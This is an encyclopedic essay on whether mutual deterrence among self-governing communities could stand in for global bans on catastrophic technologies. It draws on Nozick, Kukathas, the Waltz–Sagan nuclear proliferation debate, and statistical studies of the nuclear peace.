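# Mutual deterrence among communities as a substitute for global restriction of dangerous technology

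## The choice between global restriction and mutual deterrence

Mutual deterrence among communities is a proposed alternative to banning or limiting dangerous technology everywhere. Under this proposal, communities are allowed to hold technologies that could kill people far beyond their borders, and fear of retaliation keeps them from using them on one another. Suppose the world consists of fifty self-governing communities, and one builds a device that could kill people in all the others. It has broken none of its own laws and attacked nobody. Its members say, perhaps truthfully, that they want the device for their own defence. The other forty-nine must decide whether they may stop the project and, if not, what else will protect them.

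A community is any self-governing group, whether or not it is a state, that lives by its own values and makes its own rules about technology. The device is a catastrophic capability, meaning a technology whose use or escape could kill very large numbers of people outside the community that holds it. The fifty communities form a pluralist order, in which many communities govern themselves under minimal common rules. It is hard to say how minimal those rules can remain once one community is able to kill everyone in the others.

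### Why people value a pluralist order

The American philosopher Robert Nozick made a well-known case for such an order in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He starts from the fact that people differ. He lists several dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Henry Ford, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for them all. He also argues that no society can realise every good at once, so a range of communities that trade goods off differently lets more people live close to the way they want.

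Nozick's remaining argument is that even if one kind of society were best for everyone, nobody could work out its details by thinking alone. He contrasts design devices, which settle on a single plan and build it, with filter devices, which try many candidates and discard the failures. His utopia is "a framework for utopias" in which people do the filtering by trying various communities and leaving or changing the ones they dislike. Some communities empty out, while others grow and are imitated.

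The framework is libertarian, but the communities inside it need not be. A community may restrict which books circulate, or require equal sharing, as a kibbutz does, and refuse to let any member opt out of sharing. One community could likewise reject advanced machinery altogether while its neighbour built whatever it liked. A pluralist therefore has a reason to regret a global ban even when it is wise, because it ends an experiment before anyone has seen the result. But the filter has an important weakness here, because it works only if a failed experiment mostly harms people who joined it and can leave.

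The political theorist Chandran Kukathas reaches a similar picture by starting from freedom of association, which *The Liberal Archipelago* (Kukathas 2003) makes the fundamental principle of a free society. Kukathas describes such a society as an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions with no hierarchy of authorities. Political society is itself one association among others, and it rests on its members' willingness to stay. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that in practice minority groups get no special rights, but they may run themselves illiberally, and members who object can go elsewhere. In Big Think's *Plato and Hobbes*, Kukathas adds that the islands appear and disappear, and that this picture favours norms of toleration over norms of justice.

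### What the common rules may forbid

Nozick gives his central authority only a few tasks: to stop communities from invading others and seizing their people or assets, to settle disputes that the parties cannot settle peacefully, and to enforce each individual's right to leave. Using the device on a neighbour would plainly break such rules, but it is much less clear whether building it would.

An earlier chapter of the same book bears on the question, although Nozick is discussing nations and private protection agencies, the security firms from which a state emerges in his theory. He imagines a country, Y, that is growing stronger and might one day attack its neighbour X. Neutral experts put the chance at, say, 5 per cent over ten years. In a second version, Y has just developed a device with a 5 per cent chance of conquering X and a 95 per cent chance of doing nothing. Y has committed itself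 to using the device within a week, and the countdown has begun. The risk to X is the same in both versions. Nozick nevertheless thinks X may attack to stop the countdown, but not to stop Y from growing stronger.

The cases differ in whether the harm still depends on a decision. His tentative principle is that nobody may prohibit an act that will cause harm only if the agent later chooses to do wrong, unless the act is a planned step toward that wrong. Others may prohibit an act that is likely enough to cause harm without any further choice by anyone.

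Nozick considers the objection that by the time Y decides to do wrong, X may be too weak to prevent it. He replies that if arming does not commit Y to later wrongdoing, and Y has good, non-aggressive reasons to arm, it is "not absurd" to require X to hold back, even if this leaves X somewhat weaker later. That reply is easier to accept for ordinary armies, which usually leave a defender some time to respond, than for a device that could destroy the defender in a day.

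Applied to the fifty communities, the principle would permit a weapon that somebody has to launch but allow a ban on something likely to escape on its own. Nozick does not know how likely escape would have to be. He admits that a natural-rights tradition that counts the theft of a penny as a violation has no principled way to decide which probabilities of harm are too high to impose on others. He also notices that many acts, each too safe to worry anyone, can add up to a serious danger, and that deciding which of them to allow seems to require a central apparatus. Fifty careful laboratories would raise the same problem. On the interpretation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, his minimal state may restrain moderately risky conduct if it compensates the people whom the restraint disadvantages, so a community that had to close its laboratory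 might have a claim to payment.

Kukathas's principle gives less guidance. He has evident anarchist sympathies but, as Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) points out, does not rule out every role for the state. Freedom of association and the right to leave limit what a community may do to its own members, chiefly by forbidding it to hold them against their will. By themselves, they do not settle how much danger a community may impose on people who never joined it. The right to leave also does not help people escape a danger that reaches every community.

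### The two answers

Global restriction is a ban or limit on a technology that binds every community, with some way to check compliance and enforce the rule. For the fifty communities, this requires inspectors whom no community can turn away and a body that can overrule any community that refuses. The communities also have to agree on which dangers justify the intrusion. To a pluralist, this is a great deal of common government, and these are real drawbacks of restriction.

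Mutual deterrence seems to require much less than global restriction. Each community keeps the means to retaliate and lets the others know it. No central authority has to inspect anything or judge anyone's motives. The communities also don't seem to need shared values, since a monastic settlement and a gambling town can disagree about nearly everything and still both prefer not to be destroyed.

Deterrence also fits Nozick's principle closely. A threat works by influencing someone's choice, and Nozick protects arming because someone must still choose to use the weapon before it causes harm. If the device can do its damage without anyone deciding to use it, there is no decision for a threat to change, and Nozick would let the neighbours prohibit it. A pluralist who relies on him therefore has grounds for accepting some restriction, regardless of how well deterrence works.

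### Punishment, denial and striking second

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a punishment that would outweigh what the actor stands to gain. In *Minimum Deterrence as a Vulnerability in the Market Provision of National Defense*, the economist Joseph Newhard (2017) takes two requirements for deterrence from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. The deterring side must be able to inflict the punishment and must convince the other side that it will. In Kahn's words, the threat should be "frightening" and "inexorable".

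Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, without threatening punishment. The academic Glenn Snyder first defined the idea in 1960, according to the Royal Australian Navy (2025). The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) explains that, in military practice, the defender keeps enough force near the likely point of attack to show that victory would be difficult or impossible. The defender inflicts pain only while resisting the attack and does not counter-attack afterwards. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* compares this to securing a parked car, where cameras, locks or an empty back seat lead a thief to choose an easier target.

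Punishment requires that the victim still be able to punish. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, and it is more demanding than owning a weapon. Newhard takes a list of requirements from the strategist Albert Wohlstetter. The retaliatory force must

- operate stably in peacetime;
- survive the enemy's attack;
- receive the decision to retaliate;
- reach the enemy's territory;
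- get through the defences there;
- destroy its targets.

A force that would fail at any of these steps is worse than a weak deterrent. It tempts a rival to strike while the force is exposed. The rival may also strike out of fear, since a community that knows its weapons are vulnerable has a reason to use them early.

A preventive first strike aims to stop a rival from acquiring a capability, while a pre-emptive one aims to forestall an attack that the striker believes is imminent. If the forty-nine bombed the laboratory before its staff had finished the device, the attack would be preventive. If they bombed it because they believed a launch was hours away, it would be pre-emptive. Nozick does not distinguish the two terms, but his countdown example supports pre-emption, and he rules out most preventive attacks by denying that X may attack a neighbour for getting stronger.

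### The deterrence condition

The encyclopedia article *Deterrence theory* gives a common formula for when a threat should work. The probability that the deterring side carries out its threat, multiplied by the cost to the attacker, must exceed the probability that the attack succeeds, multiplied by its benefits. For a technology whose user may be hard to identify, it helps to split the probability of retaliation in two, because a victim can fail to retaliate either for want of a culprit or for want of will. The deterrence condition then reads:

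**a × r × L > G**

Here *a* is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, *r* is the chance of retaliation after that, *L* is the loss that retaliation inflicts, and *G* is the attacker's gain, discounted for the chance that the attack fails. *L* and *G* are in the same units and reflect what the attacker cares about.

A missile attack is easy to trace if many observers see the launch. Suppose the chance of tracing the attack (*a*) is 0.95, the chance of retaliation if it is traced (*r*) is 0.8, the attacker's loss from retaliation (*L*) is 100 and its gain from the attack (*G*) is 5. The chance of suffering retaliation is then 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, and the expected loss is 0.76 × 100, or 76. This exceeds the gain of 5, so the attack is not worthwhile.

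These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show how much margin deterrence has when an attack is traceable. With the same loss and gain, the condition holds as long as the combined chance of identification and retaliation stays above 5 per cent. Denial also helps, because good defences lower *G* without changing the left side of the condition. *L* depends on the attacker as much as on the weapon. A community whose members welcomed martyrdom would have a small *L* whatever its neighbours could do to it. Later sections cover how each term changes when there are many communities, when an attack leaves few traces, and when the harm comes from an unintended release.

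### Who defends the substitution

The full proposal is that deterrence should replace restriction for every catastrophic capability and among communities of every kind. It has no obvious defender. Even libertarian writers on nuclear weapons, who are natural candidates, do not go that far, and they differ in how much of the proposal they accept.

Bertrand Lemennicier comes nearest to defending mutual deterrence among communities as a substitute for global restriction, in a chapter called "Nuclear Weapons: Proliferation or Monopoly?". A hostile essay, Mises Wire's *Nuclear Weapons*, quotes him as calling possession of these weapons by "all players" a good. It also reports a game-theoretic model in which the frequency of nuclear war approaches zero as the number of nuclear powers approaches infinity. However, his argument is about countries and covers only nuclear weapons. The essay objects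 that he never considers disarmament and that he treats a hydrogen bomb as a means of self-defence like any other. His reported conclusion also relies on reasoning about an arms race between two countries, which is weak support for a claim about an unlimited number of them.

The Mises Institute's *If America Splits Up, What Happens to the Nukes?* applies the argument to smaller political units. The institute, which promotes libertarian economics, published it as part of a case for secession. The article argues that an American successor state would need well under a hundred hidden or mobile warheads to deter a nuclear attack, and cites Israel, which has roughly eighty, as proof that a small country can do this. It too deals only with states and nuclear weapons, and it says that some successor states would have no arsenal and would rely on a neighbour's for protection.

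Newhard extends nuclear deterrence beyond states, arguing that private defence agencies in a society without government must acquire nuclear weapons and the means to deliver them deep into enemy territory. These weapons are meant to deter states. Among the agencies' own clients, he wants the rule against aggression strictly enforced, so he is not proposing that neighbouring communities deter one another.

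Other writers at least as hostile to government want such weapons prohibited. The Mises Wire essay quotes the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard condemning the use or threat of nuclear weapons as a crime against humanity, because nobody can aim them only at the guilty. EconLog (2009) recounts that he also thought decentralised deterrence might work better against the Soviet Union than the existing system did. *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Weapon Control* suggests, as one possible answer, that nuclear bombs are "necessarily invasive" and so may be prohibited. A market anarchist writing for Mises Wire would treat private possession of weapons of mass destruction as a tort or a crime, and asks whether Kent, Ohio, would need them against Akron. Enforcing that rule on Akron with no government above it raises the same problem as the fifty communities.

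Few specialists support replacing restriction with mutual deterrence, even for nuclear weapons. The political scientist John Mueller, himself a critic of anti-proliferation policy, writes in *At All Costs* that the "vast majority" of analysts are alarmed by the spread of nuclear weapons.

The full case for mutual deterrence has to be assembled from arguments that different people defend. Nozick and Kukathas give reasons to want many communities, and Nozick's tentative principle gives a reason not to forbid them to arm. The claim that armed communities would leave one another alone draws on the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who argued that the spread of nuclear weapons among states makes war less likely. Scott Sagan argued against him that the organisations handling the weapons are too fallible for that. The full case needs Waltz's claim to hold also for communities that are not states,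 and for technologies whose use may not be traceable to the user.

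## Waltz's case for the spread of nuclear weapons and Sagan's case against it

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Adelphi Paper 171), Waltz (1981) argued that the world would become safer if more countries acquired nuclear weapons, provided they did so slowly. Seven countries had acquired them by then, counting India and Israel, and most people expected each newcomer to make the world more dangerous. Waltz's study is a good place to start in judging deterrence for a pluralist order because he tries to explain how armed neighbours can keep the peace without a higher authority to enforce it.

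### From self-help to nuclear peace

Waltz describes states as living in anarchy, where no higher authority will protect them and each has to see to its own security. The harder that is, the less peacefully they live. When weapons favour conquest, even a state that wants only to be safe may attack. Germany before the First World War, for example, had enemies on two sides and planned to defeat France before Russia could mobilise. Neighbours have less to fear from each other when weapons favour holding on to what they already have.

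Waltz thinks nuclear weapons favour the state that holds them. A state that can destroy an invader's cities doesn't need extra territory as a buffer, which removes an old motive for war. An invader also faces more danger the more it succeeds, because the victim is most likely to use its weapons when it is about to lose everything. Governments also take more care when a mistake would do more harm. Waltz asks, "Why fight if you can't win much and might lose everything?" Britain and France drifted into the Crimean War in 1854 with vague aims and little information, expecting an easy win. Waltz contrasts them with Kennedy and Khrushchev, who were more careful during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

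Waltz also believes that miscalculation causes wars, yet he welcomes uncertainty about how a nuclear war would go. He argues that governments entering a conventional war can hope to win and expect to survive if they lose, while those entering a nuclear war don't know whether they will survive.

Waltz answers an old puzzle about threats in the same way. If a surprise attack destroyed a country's largest city, striking back would not restore the city and might bring more warheads. A sensible leader might therefore refrain, and a ruthless attacker might count on it. Waltz replies that strategists who worry about this should consider the attacker's position instead of the victim's, because no attacker can safely stake its own cities on the victim's good sense. He borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's phrase, "the threat that leaves something to chance", and concludes that an attacker will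 hold back if it believes the victim might retaliate, even if it isn't certain.

In the deterrence condition, a × r × L > G, this means that a huge loss, *L*, can make up for a small chance of retaliation, *r*. If the attacker would gain 5 and lose 1,000 to retaliation, the combined chance of identification and retaliation has to exceed only 0.5 per cent. If the loss would be 8, as it might be in a lost border war, the chance has to exceed 62.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, and Waltz distrusts such arithmetic, since he thinks states hold back precisely because they cannot know how much they would lose. With or without the arithmetic, deterrence works only if the attacker cares about the loss and *a*, the chance of identification, is not close to zero.

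Waltz thinks *r* is usually higher than sceptics suppose when a state is defending its own land, because it values that land more than the invader does. Small states benefit most because they have only themselves to protect, whereas the United States had to persuade the Soviet Union that it would risk American cities for West German ones. By the same reasoning, Waltz accepts that nuclear threats are hard to believe where ownership is in dispute, and he did not expect them to protect the territories Israel had occupied. Two communities with claims to the same river valley would have the same difficulty.

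### Why a small force might be enough

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for much of the 1960s, held that deterring the Soviet Union required the ability to destroy a fifth to a fourth of its population and half to two-thirds of its industry. Waltz calls American estimates of what deterrence requires "absurdly high". He asks whether Libya would try to destroy Israel's nuclear weapons if two surviving bombs might then fall on Tripoli and Benghazi.

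The bombs have to survive an attack, but Waltz considers this easy. They are small and light, and people who believe that terrorists could hide one should believe that a government could too. A minor power might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let others guess that it had more. An attacker would need to know how many there were, where each one was, and that none would move or fire before the attack arrived. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised that a strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba would destroy 90 per cent of them, but would not promise 100 per cent.

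If this is right, deterrence is cheap. A state that can already do unacceptable damage gains nothing by matching its rival's additional warheads, so it has no reason to join an arms race. That would help a pluralist order, because if only rich communities could afford a deterrent, the others would depend on their goodwill.

### Rulers, blackmail and the pace of the spread

Following the political scientist Shai Feldman, Waltz requires only that rulers be "sensitive to costs", not that they be wise or even rational in any demanding sense. He says rulers want to have a country that they can continue to rule. His examples are the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin, who stopped goading Britain once it seemed that British troops might come, and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who contained his clashes with Egypt in 1977.

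Hitler is the obvious difficulty for Waltz's argument. Waltz thinks that nuclear weapons would have deterred him in 1939, when his calculations were still realistic. He concedes that it is easy to imagine Hitler firing such weapons in 1945, whatever the consequences for Germany, but he answers that a ruler facing certain defeat may lose his authority and that nobody would push a nuclear state that far. In *Sagan Responds*, part of a 2010 exchange with Waltz, Sagan describes Hitler as a leader who did not fear the consequences of war and who by 1945 thought the German people deserved destruction, which means that *L* is small for such a ruler.

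Waltz's argument also assumes that nuclear weapons spread slowly. He expected ten, twelve or eighteen nuclear states one day, and thought rapid spread might be destabilising because governments need time to learn what the weapons do and do not allow. So far the spread has been slow. President Kennedy speculated in 1963 that fifteen to twenty countries might have the weapons by 1975. In *Waltz Responds*, Waltz counted nine in 2010, and attributed the slow growth to the fact that most countries feel secure enough without them. A technology that is cheaper to build or easier to copy might spread faster.

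Waltz worried less than most people about unstable governments acquiring nuclear weapons. He argued that a bomb programme takes years of steady administration, so leaders who may soon lose power rarely start one. A stable state might build the bomb and later fall apart, but Waltz could not see whom the factions would aim it at. He said that if one faction did fire a warhead at another's stronghold, it would be a national tragedy rather than an international one.

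Waltz thinks nuclear blackmail works only under special conditions. Threats had more effect when only one country had nuclear weapons, and they may be believable when the blackmailer has already lost troops in a war, as the United States had in Korea by 1953. Otherwise the threat is too monstrous to believe. For example, an Arab state that threatened to destroy Tel Aviv unless Israel left the West Bank would invite its own destruction.

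Waltz discusses anonymous attack only briefly. A radical state might explode a bomb in an Israeli city to wreck a peace settlement, but it could not be sure of staying unidentified, and Waltz doubts that anyone would run the risk. He also warns that a nuclear Libya would have to be careful even in its speeches, because a country that had suffered an anonymous attack might pretend that its spies had traced it to Libya, and retaliate. He offers this as a reason for caution, but it also weakens his case. A threat of retaliation deters only to the extent that attackers fare worse than states that hold back, and that difference shrinks if victims punish whoever is convenient.

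### What a deterrent has to satisfy

Sagan's chapter *More Will Be Worse* revises his 1994 article "The Perils of Proliferation" and appears in the book of debate that he and Waltz first published in 1995. Sagan agrees there that states have an interest in making deterrence work. He and Waltz each name three requirements for deterrence, and their lists differ slightly.

| | Waltz | Sagan |
|---|---|---|
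| Preventive war | Not on his list | No state may attack a rival that is still building its first weapons |
| Surviving an attack | Part of the force must appear able to survive an attack and launch one of its own | Both sides must have forces that could survive an attack and retaliate |
| False alarms | Survival of the force must not require early firing on what may be a false alarm | Not a separate requirement; he discusses false warnings under accidents |
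| Accidents and unauthorised use | The weapons must not be susceptible to either | The arsenals must not be prone to either |

Sagan begins earlier than Waltz, with the period when only one side has nuclear weapons. Waltz discusses this period too, but he argues that states tempted by preventive war usually have good reason to resist. A state that strikes early, when its rival certainly has no bomb, must keep bombing or occupy the country to stop the rival from restarting its weapons program. If it waits, it cannot be sure that the rival has no bomb to use in reply.

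The lists also differ on whether a force must be able to survive an attack. Sagan's requires this, but Waltz's requires only that the force appear able to, so a community could meet his condition by bluffing successfully.

### Why organisations may fail the requirements

Sagan draws his argument from organisation theory, whereas some critics of deterrence say that certain leaders are too stupid or unstable for it. He argues that leaders may intend to act rationally, but large organisations supply their information, draw up their options and carry out their orders.

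Such organisations have a limited ability to calculate and coordinate, which theorists call bounded rationality. Their members work by routine and often accept the first option that is good enough. They look for danger where experience and training have taught them to look, and may pursue a measurable target until they lose sight of its purpose. They also disagree about goals, as when sales departments quarrel with production departments, or doctors with hospital administrators. Missile crews and their commanders, or the navy and the general staff, may likewise want different things, so a decision can benefit one unit but harm the country.

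Sagan gives five reasons why this should make officers readier than civilians to favour preventive war:

- They tend to think that war is inevitable in the long term, partly because of who joins the profession and how it shapes them. Fighting now, while ahead, then looks better than fighting later.
- Their training concentrates on military victory, so the diplomatic, moral and domestic costs of attacking count for less with them.
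- They prefer offensive plans and decisive operations, which let them fight on their own terms while the enemy reacts.
- They plan one step at a time, and neglect the problems of managing the world after the war.
- They see those problems as the politicians' job.

Sagan looks for evidence first in the United States, which he considers a hard test because its forces are highly professional and under strong civilian control. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining warned his fellow chiefs of staff that drifting until the Soviet Union could destroy the country would be a "suicidal path". The next year Admiral Arthur Radford told the National Security Council that the chiefs could "guarantee" success in a nuclear war only if it came before the Soviet Union had plenty of atomic weapons. President Eisenhower had already asked a group of officers what they would do with such a victory, which he said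 would leave them a ruined area from the Elbe to Vladivostok, without government or communications.

This evidence shows only that soldiers advocated preventive war, and Sagan does not claim that the United States almost attacked. Civilians also called for preventive war, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, the mathematician John von Neumann and Truman's navy secretary. In the 1960s officials under Kennedy and Johnson approached Moscow, hoping it would join, or at least tolerate, a strike on China's nuclear programme. Soldiers and civilians therefore differ only in degree in their support for preventive war. In Sagan's American cases, however, civilians who weighed more than the military odds refused to attack, and he fears that nobody will be able to refuse where officers run the government.

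Officers may also neglect to protect the weapons. Concrete shelters compete for money with missiles and aircraft, which the services value more. Officers who expect to strike first have little reason to prepare for being struck. Military routines can also reveal hidden forces. In the 1950s the US Strategic Air Command planned to send its bombers in a crisis to overseas bases that a surprise attack could have destroyed. It changed the plan only after civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, appealed to its superiors. US Navy leaders did not want the missile submarines that became the country's safest nuclear force. Soviet Navy leaders gave away a secret communications cable by putting up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there.

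China's early arsenal offers some support to both Sagan and Waltz. According to Sagan, China tested a bomb in 1964 but had no secure second-strike capability until the early 1980s, partly because the officers in charge of its missiles pressed for more of them and did little to protect those they had. In 1981, Waltz considered an estimate that the Soviet Union had located virtually every Chinese missile and aircraft, and replied that "virtually" was not good enough for a government that might lose Moscow. Both could be right, since the Chinese armed forces may have been slow to protect their weapons and Soviet leaders may still have been afraid to attack. But Sagan adds that the Soviet military prepared a possible strike in 1969. He says the Politburo withheld approval at least partly because the United States put its own nuclear forces on alert, which suggests that American weapons may have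 helped protect China.

Sagan's argument about accidents builds on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable over time in systems whose parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee and where events follow one another too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices can make accidents more likely by adding interactions. Staff who expect blame do not report mistakes, so the organisation fails to learn from them. Sagan cites several American near-accidents during the Cold War. He expects new nuclear states to do worse because they have less money for safety devices, secrecy keeps outsiders from checking their work, and neighbouring states may have only minutes to judge a warning.

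Their leaders may also hand launch authority to subordinates for fear of dying in a first strike. Saddam Hussein did this with chemical and biological warheads in the Gulf War of 1990–91. His officers were to fire them at Israel if they believed Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack, and a severed communications link alone might have convinced them.

### Whether interests predict behaviour

Waltz argues that new nuclear states will look after their weapons because they have "every incentive to do so". Sagan replies that this confuses prescription with prediction, since what a rational state should do doesn't settle what its officers, technicians and guards will do. Lithuania, for example, had a clear interest in keeping its Ignalina nuclear power plant safe. In 1992 a programmer there reported finding a virus in the computer running the safety systems. Investigators concluded that he had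 planted it himself to earn a bonus for improving safety.

Waltz had anticipated parts of this objection in 1981. He thought soldiers might be more cautious than civilians, because generals dislike uncertainty and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would look like. Sagan accepts that officers may be no more warlike than civilians in most crises. For example, when China entered the Korean War in 1950, both Truman's senior military advisers and his civilian ones recommended against using the atomic bomb. Sagan's claim is limited to attacks on a rival who is catching up.

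Waltz also replies that a state able to build the bomb must have or hire expert scientists and engineers. This shows that a country can master the technology, but not that those experts will have authority over the officers who deploy the weapons. Waltz adds that every earlier nuclear state managed to control its crude first arsenal, when relations among them were at their worst. That evidence supports his case, though it comes from only a handful of countries.

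Waltz's best defence is that his account of peace requires only an aversion to catastrophic risk, which a sluggish bureaucracy can have as easily as a clever one. This defence is stronger for deliberate attacks on an armed rival than for accidents, where nobody may realise that they are running the risk. Sagan also finds an inconsistency in Waltz's treatment of the superpowers. Waltz blames "fuzzy thinking" for their building far more weapons than deterrence required. Sagan asks why, if governments can think badly enough to build too many weapons, their armed forces could not think badly enough to leave them exposed.

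In his earlier *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz relied on selection rather than assuming that states are rational. Some states do well, and the rest imitate them or "fall by the wayside". Sagan accepts this version, but points out that a nuclear state may fall by the wayside by using its weapons. Nozick's filter also works by selection and has the same weakness.

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. This slightly overstates what Waltz has to prove, since he never says that deterrence cannot fail. He says that if weak states use nuclear weapons "the world will not end", and that a few warheads would probably frighten everyone into stopping, so he can tolerate an occasional small failure. Anyone extending his argument to a capability that could kill people everywhere would have to be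 right every time.

The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the second edition of the debate, faults both men. It argues that Sagan concedes Waltz's main point, since he seems to object to the spread of nuclear weapons only because organisations would manage them badly. The reviewer doubts that even perfectly managed forces would bring peace. Wars often begin without anyone choosing to start one. In 1939 Hitler and Britain each wanted the other to back down over Poland, and neither did. If each side has read Waltz and expects the other to give way, both have a reason to stand firm, and the advantage goes to whoever will run the greater risk. The deterrence condition does not capture this, because it describes one attacker making one decision against a fixed threat.

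### What depends on the bomb and what depends on the state

Many steps in Waltz's argument rely on physical facts about nuclear weapons. A few weapons do damage that nobody can overlook or prevent, yet they are easy to hide. Making them takes years and a trained staff, which slows their spread and screens out the most chaotic governments. The harm from a small arsenal is also mostly regional, so Waltz can accept that deterrence will sometimes fail.

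Other steps in Waltz's argument depend on what states are like. A state has cities in known places, rulers who want to stay in power, and borders that are usually clear enough to show when someone has crossed them. Three of the six reasons in his conclusion also concern the United States and the Soviet Union, whose balance he thought no small power could upset. He was not considering a world of many communities without superpowers.

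Sagan's argument is less tied to either. His five reasons for expecting preventive war assume a professional officer corps, and some of his worries about accidents come from the short flight times of missiles. But people in any large organisation follow routines and quarrel over goals, and the hazardous technologies Perrow studied include petrochemical plants and advanced biotechnology. A community of a few hundred people might escape some of these problems by being small, but it would also have fewer people to notice mistakes.

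## What the nuclear record shows

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so hostile states have held nuclear weapons at the same time for 77 years. Nobody has used one in war since 1945. Waltz's theory predicts this peace, but so do several others, and political scientists have tried to work out how much of it the weapons caused.

### Counting wars between nuclear states

Researchers usually list every pair of states, year by year, and record whether the two fought. They then compare pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons with pairs in which one or neither did, adjusting for other causes of war. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, estimated that war is some 2.7 million times less likely when both states have nuclear weapons. Rauchhaus also found that disputes and wars both become more likely when only one state has them.

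Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller repeated the analysis in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation* (2013) and reported that a computational error had inflated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. Their fuller study, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and were no more or less likely to have low-level conflicts. Pairs with only one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but no more wars. Bell and Miller think the low-level conflict increases because states widen their interests once they have nuclear weapons, which leads to more disputes.

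A finding of no significant reduction is weaker than a finding of no reduction. It means that the data cannot separate the effect from chance, and a count of the cases explains why. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, give these figures for 1954 to 2010, with a conflict score that rises with military hostility and battle deaths:

| Who has nuclear weapons | Pairs of states | Pair-years | Average conflict score |
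|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |
| One | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Neither | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |

Nuclear pairs have the highest rate of conflict in the table, but the comparison is misleading because states tend to build the bomb when they have enemies, while most pairs without it, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have nothing to fight about. Of the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no conflict, and some of those, such as Britain and France, are allies. Bailo and Goldsmith object that a study of all pairs gives Botswana and Costa Rica the same weight as India and Pakistan.

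Wars are even rarer. *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*, published in War on the Rocks before the fighting of 2025, counts only two cases in which the forces of two nuclear states had fought each other: China and the Soviet Union in 1969, and India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999. Only Kargil is usually thought to have passed 1,000 battle deaths, the conventional threshold for a war. One war in 1,115 pair-years gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of one in 200 to one in 44,000 pair-years. Even that range is too narrow, because it treats each year of the same rivalry as an independent trial. If a researcher puts Kargil's death toll just below 1,000, the count of wars drops to zero, and a standard regression can then push the estimated risk ever closer to zero without settling on a value.

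The political scientist Kyungwon Suh found more support for deterrence. His *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) reanalysed Bell and Miller's data and objected that they had used every pair of states and pooled the pairs as if the measured variables captured all the important differences between them. When Suh handled those differences in other ways, the evidence that nuclear weapons make their owners more aggressive was no longer robust, but there was still robust evidence that other states are less likely to start disputes with a nuclear state. This does not restore support for the figure of 2.7 million, because Suh was studying who becomes the target of military disputes, most of which never come near war.

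Suh's result is consistent with Waltz's view that nuclear weapons are good for defence but poor for blackmail. *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons* (Suh 2022) suggests that a nuclear threat is more believable from a state defending its own territory than from one seizing another's. In *How worried should U.S. policymakers be about nuclear blackmail?*, the political scientist and former Pentagon official Colin Kahl describes a study by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann that also supports Waltz's view. Across 200 coercive threats made between 1918 and 2001, nuclear states were no more successful than others. Matthew Kroenig's study of 52 pairings in nuclear crises is harder to reconcile with Waltz's claim that extra warheads give no advantage, because the side with the larger arsenal prevailed more often.

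All of this work shares a problem that the historian Francis Gavin raised. An effective threat may prevent a crisis from starting, and crises that never start don't appear in the data.

### The stability-instability paradox

Glenn Snyder, who defined deterrence by denial, noticed in 1965 that a steady nuclear balance might make smaller wars more likely, an idea known as the stability-instability paradox. If neither side would risk its cities over a border post, either may feel free to seize one. In the deterrence condition, *L* is still enormous, but *r*, the chance that anyone would inflict it over a small provocation, is close to zero. Robert Jervis, another deterrence theorist, doubted that a challenger could ever be confident enough that a small fight would stay limited.

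Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, reports that among nuclear pairs, moving from an unstable balance to a stable one is associated with a 950 per cent increase in the probability of a militarised dispute, making one about ten and a half times as likely. Comparing nuclear pairs only with one another avoids the Botswana problem, but it leaves few pairs to compare.

Most of the argument has been about India and Pakistan. Pakistan averages less than a fifth of India's military and economic capabilities on Bailo and Goldsmith's index, and it cares more about Kashmir, which both countries claim. Both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The next year Pakistani troops occupied heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. India fought to retake the heights, but its cabinet forbade its forces to cross the line. That order stood even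 in the early weeks, when Indian operations were failing, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Conditional restraint*.

It is unclear whether Pakistan's nuclear weapons explain India's restraint. India's army chief, V. P. Malik, said the government held back because it wanted international support. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly replies that a government facing an angry public and an election would not have held back for world opinion, so Pakistan's bomb must have been the reason. Bailo and Goldsmith, who compare the two accounts, see no way to decide between them on the available evidence.

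In *India & Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005), S. Paul Kapur argues that the usual account of South Asia gets the paradox backwards, and that Pakistan can risk provocations because the nuclear balance is unstable. India holds back its larger army for fear that a conventional war would turn nuclear. If that danger were negligible, India could win a conventional war. The game theorist Robert Powell built a formal model with the same implication. His challenger chooses how much force to use, and each addition improves its chances in a limited fight but also raises the risk of nuclear war. A weak state that would lose a contest of strength can use that risk to make the outcome depend on resolve instead, if it cares deeply about the issue. This is worse for a pluralist order than Snyder's version, because the weaker party benefits from keeping the danger real.

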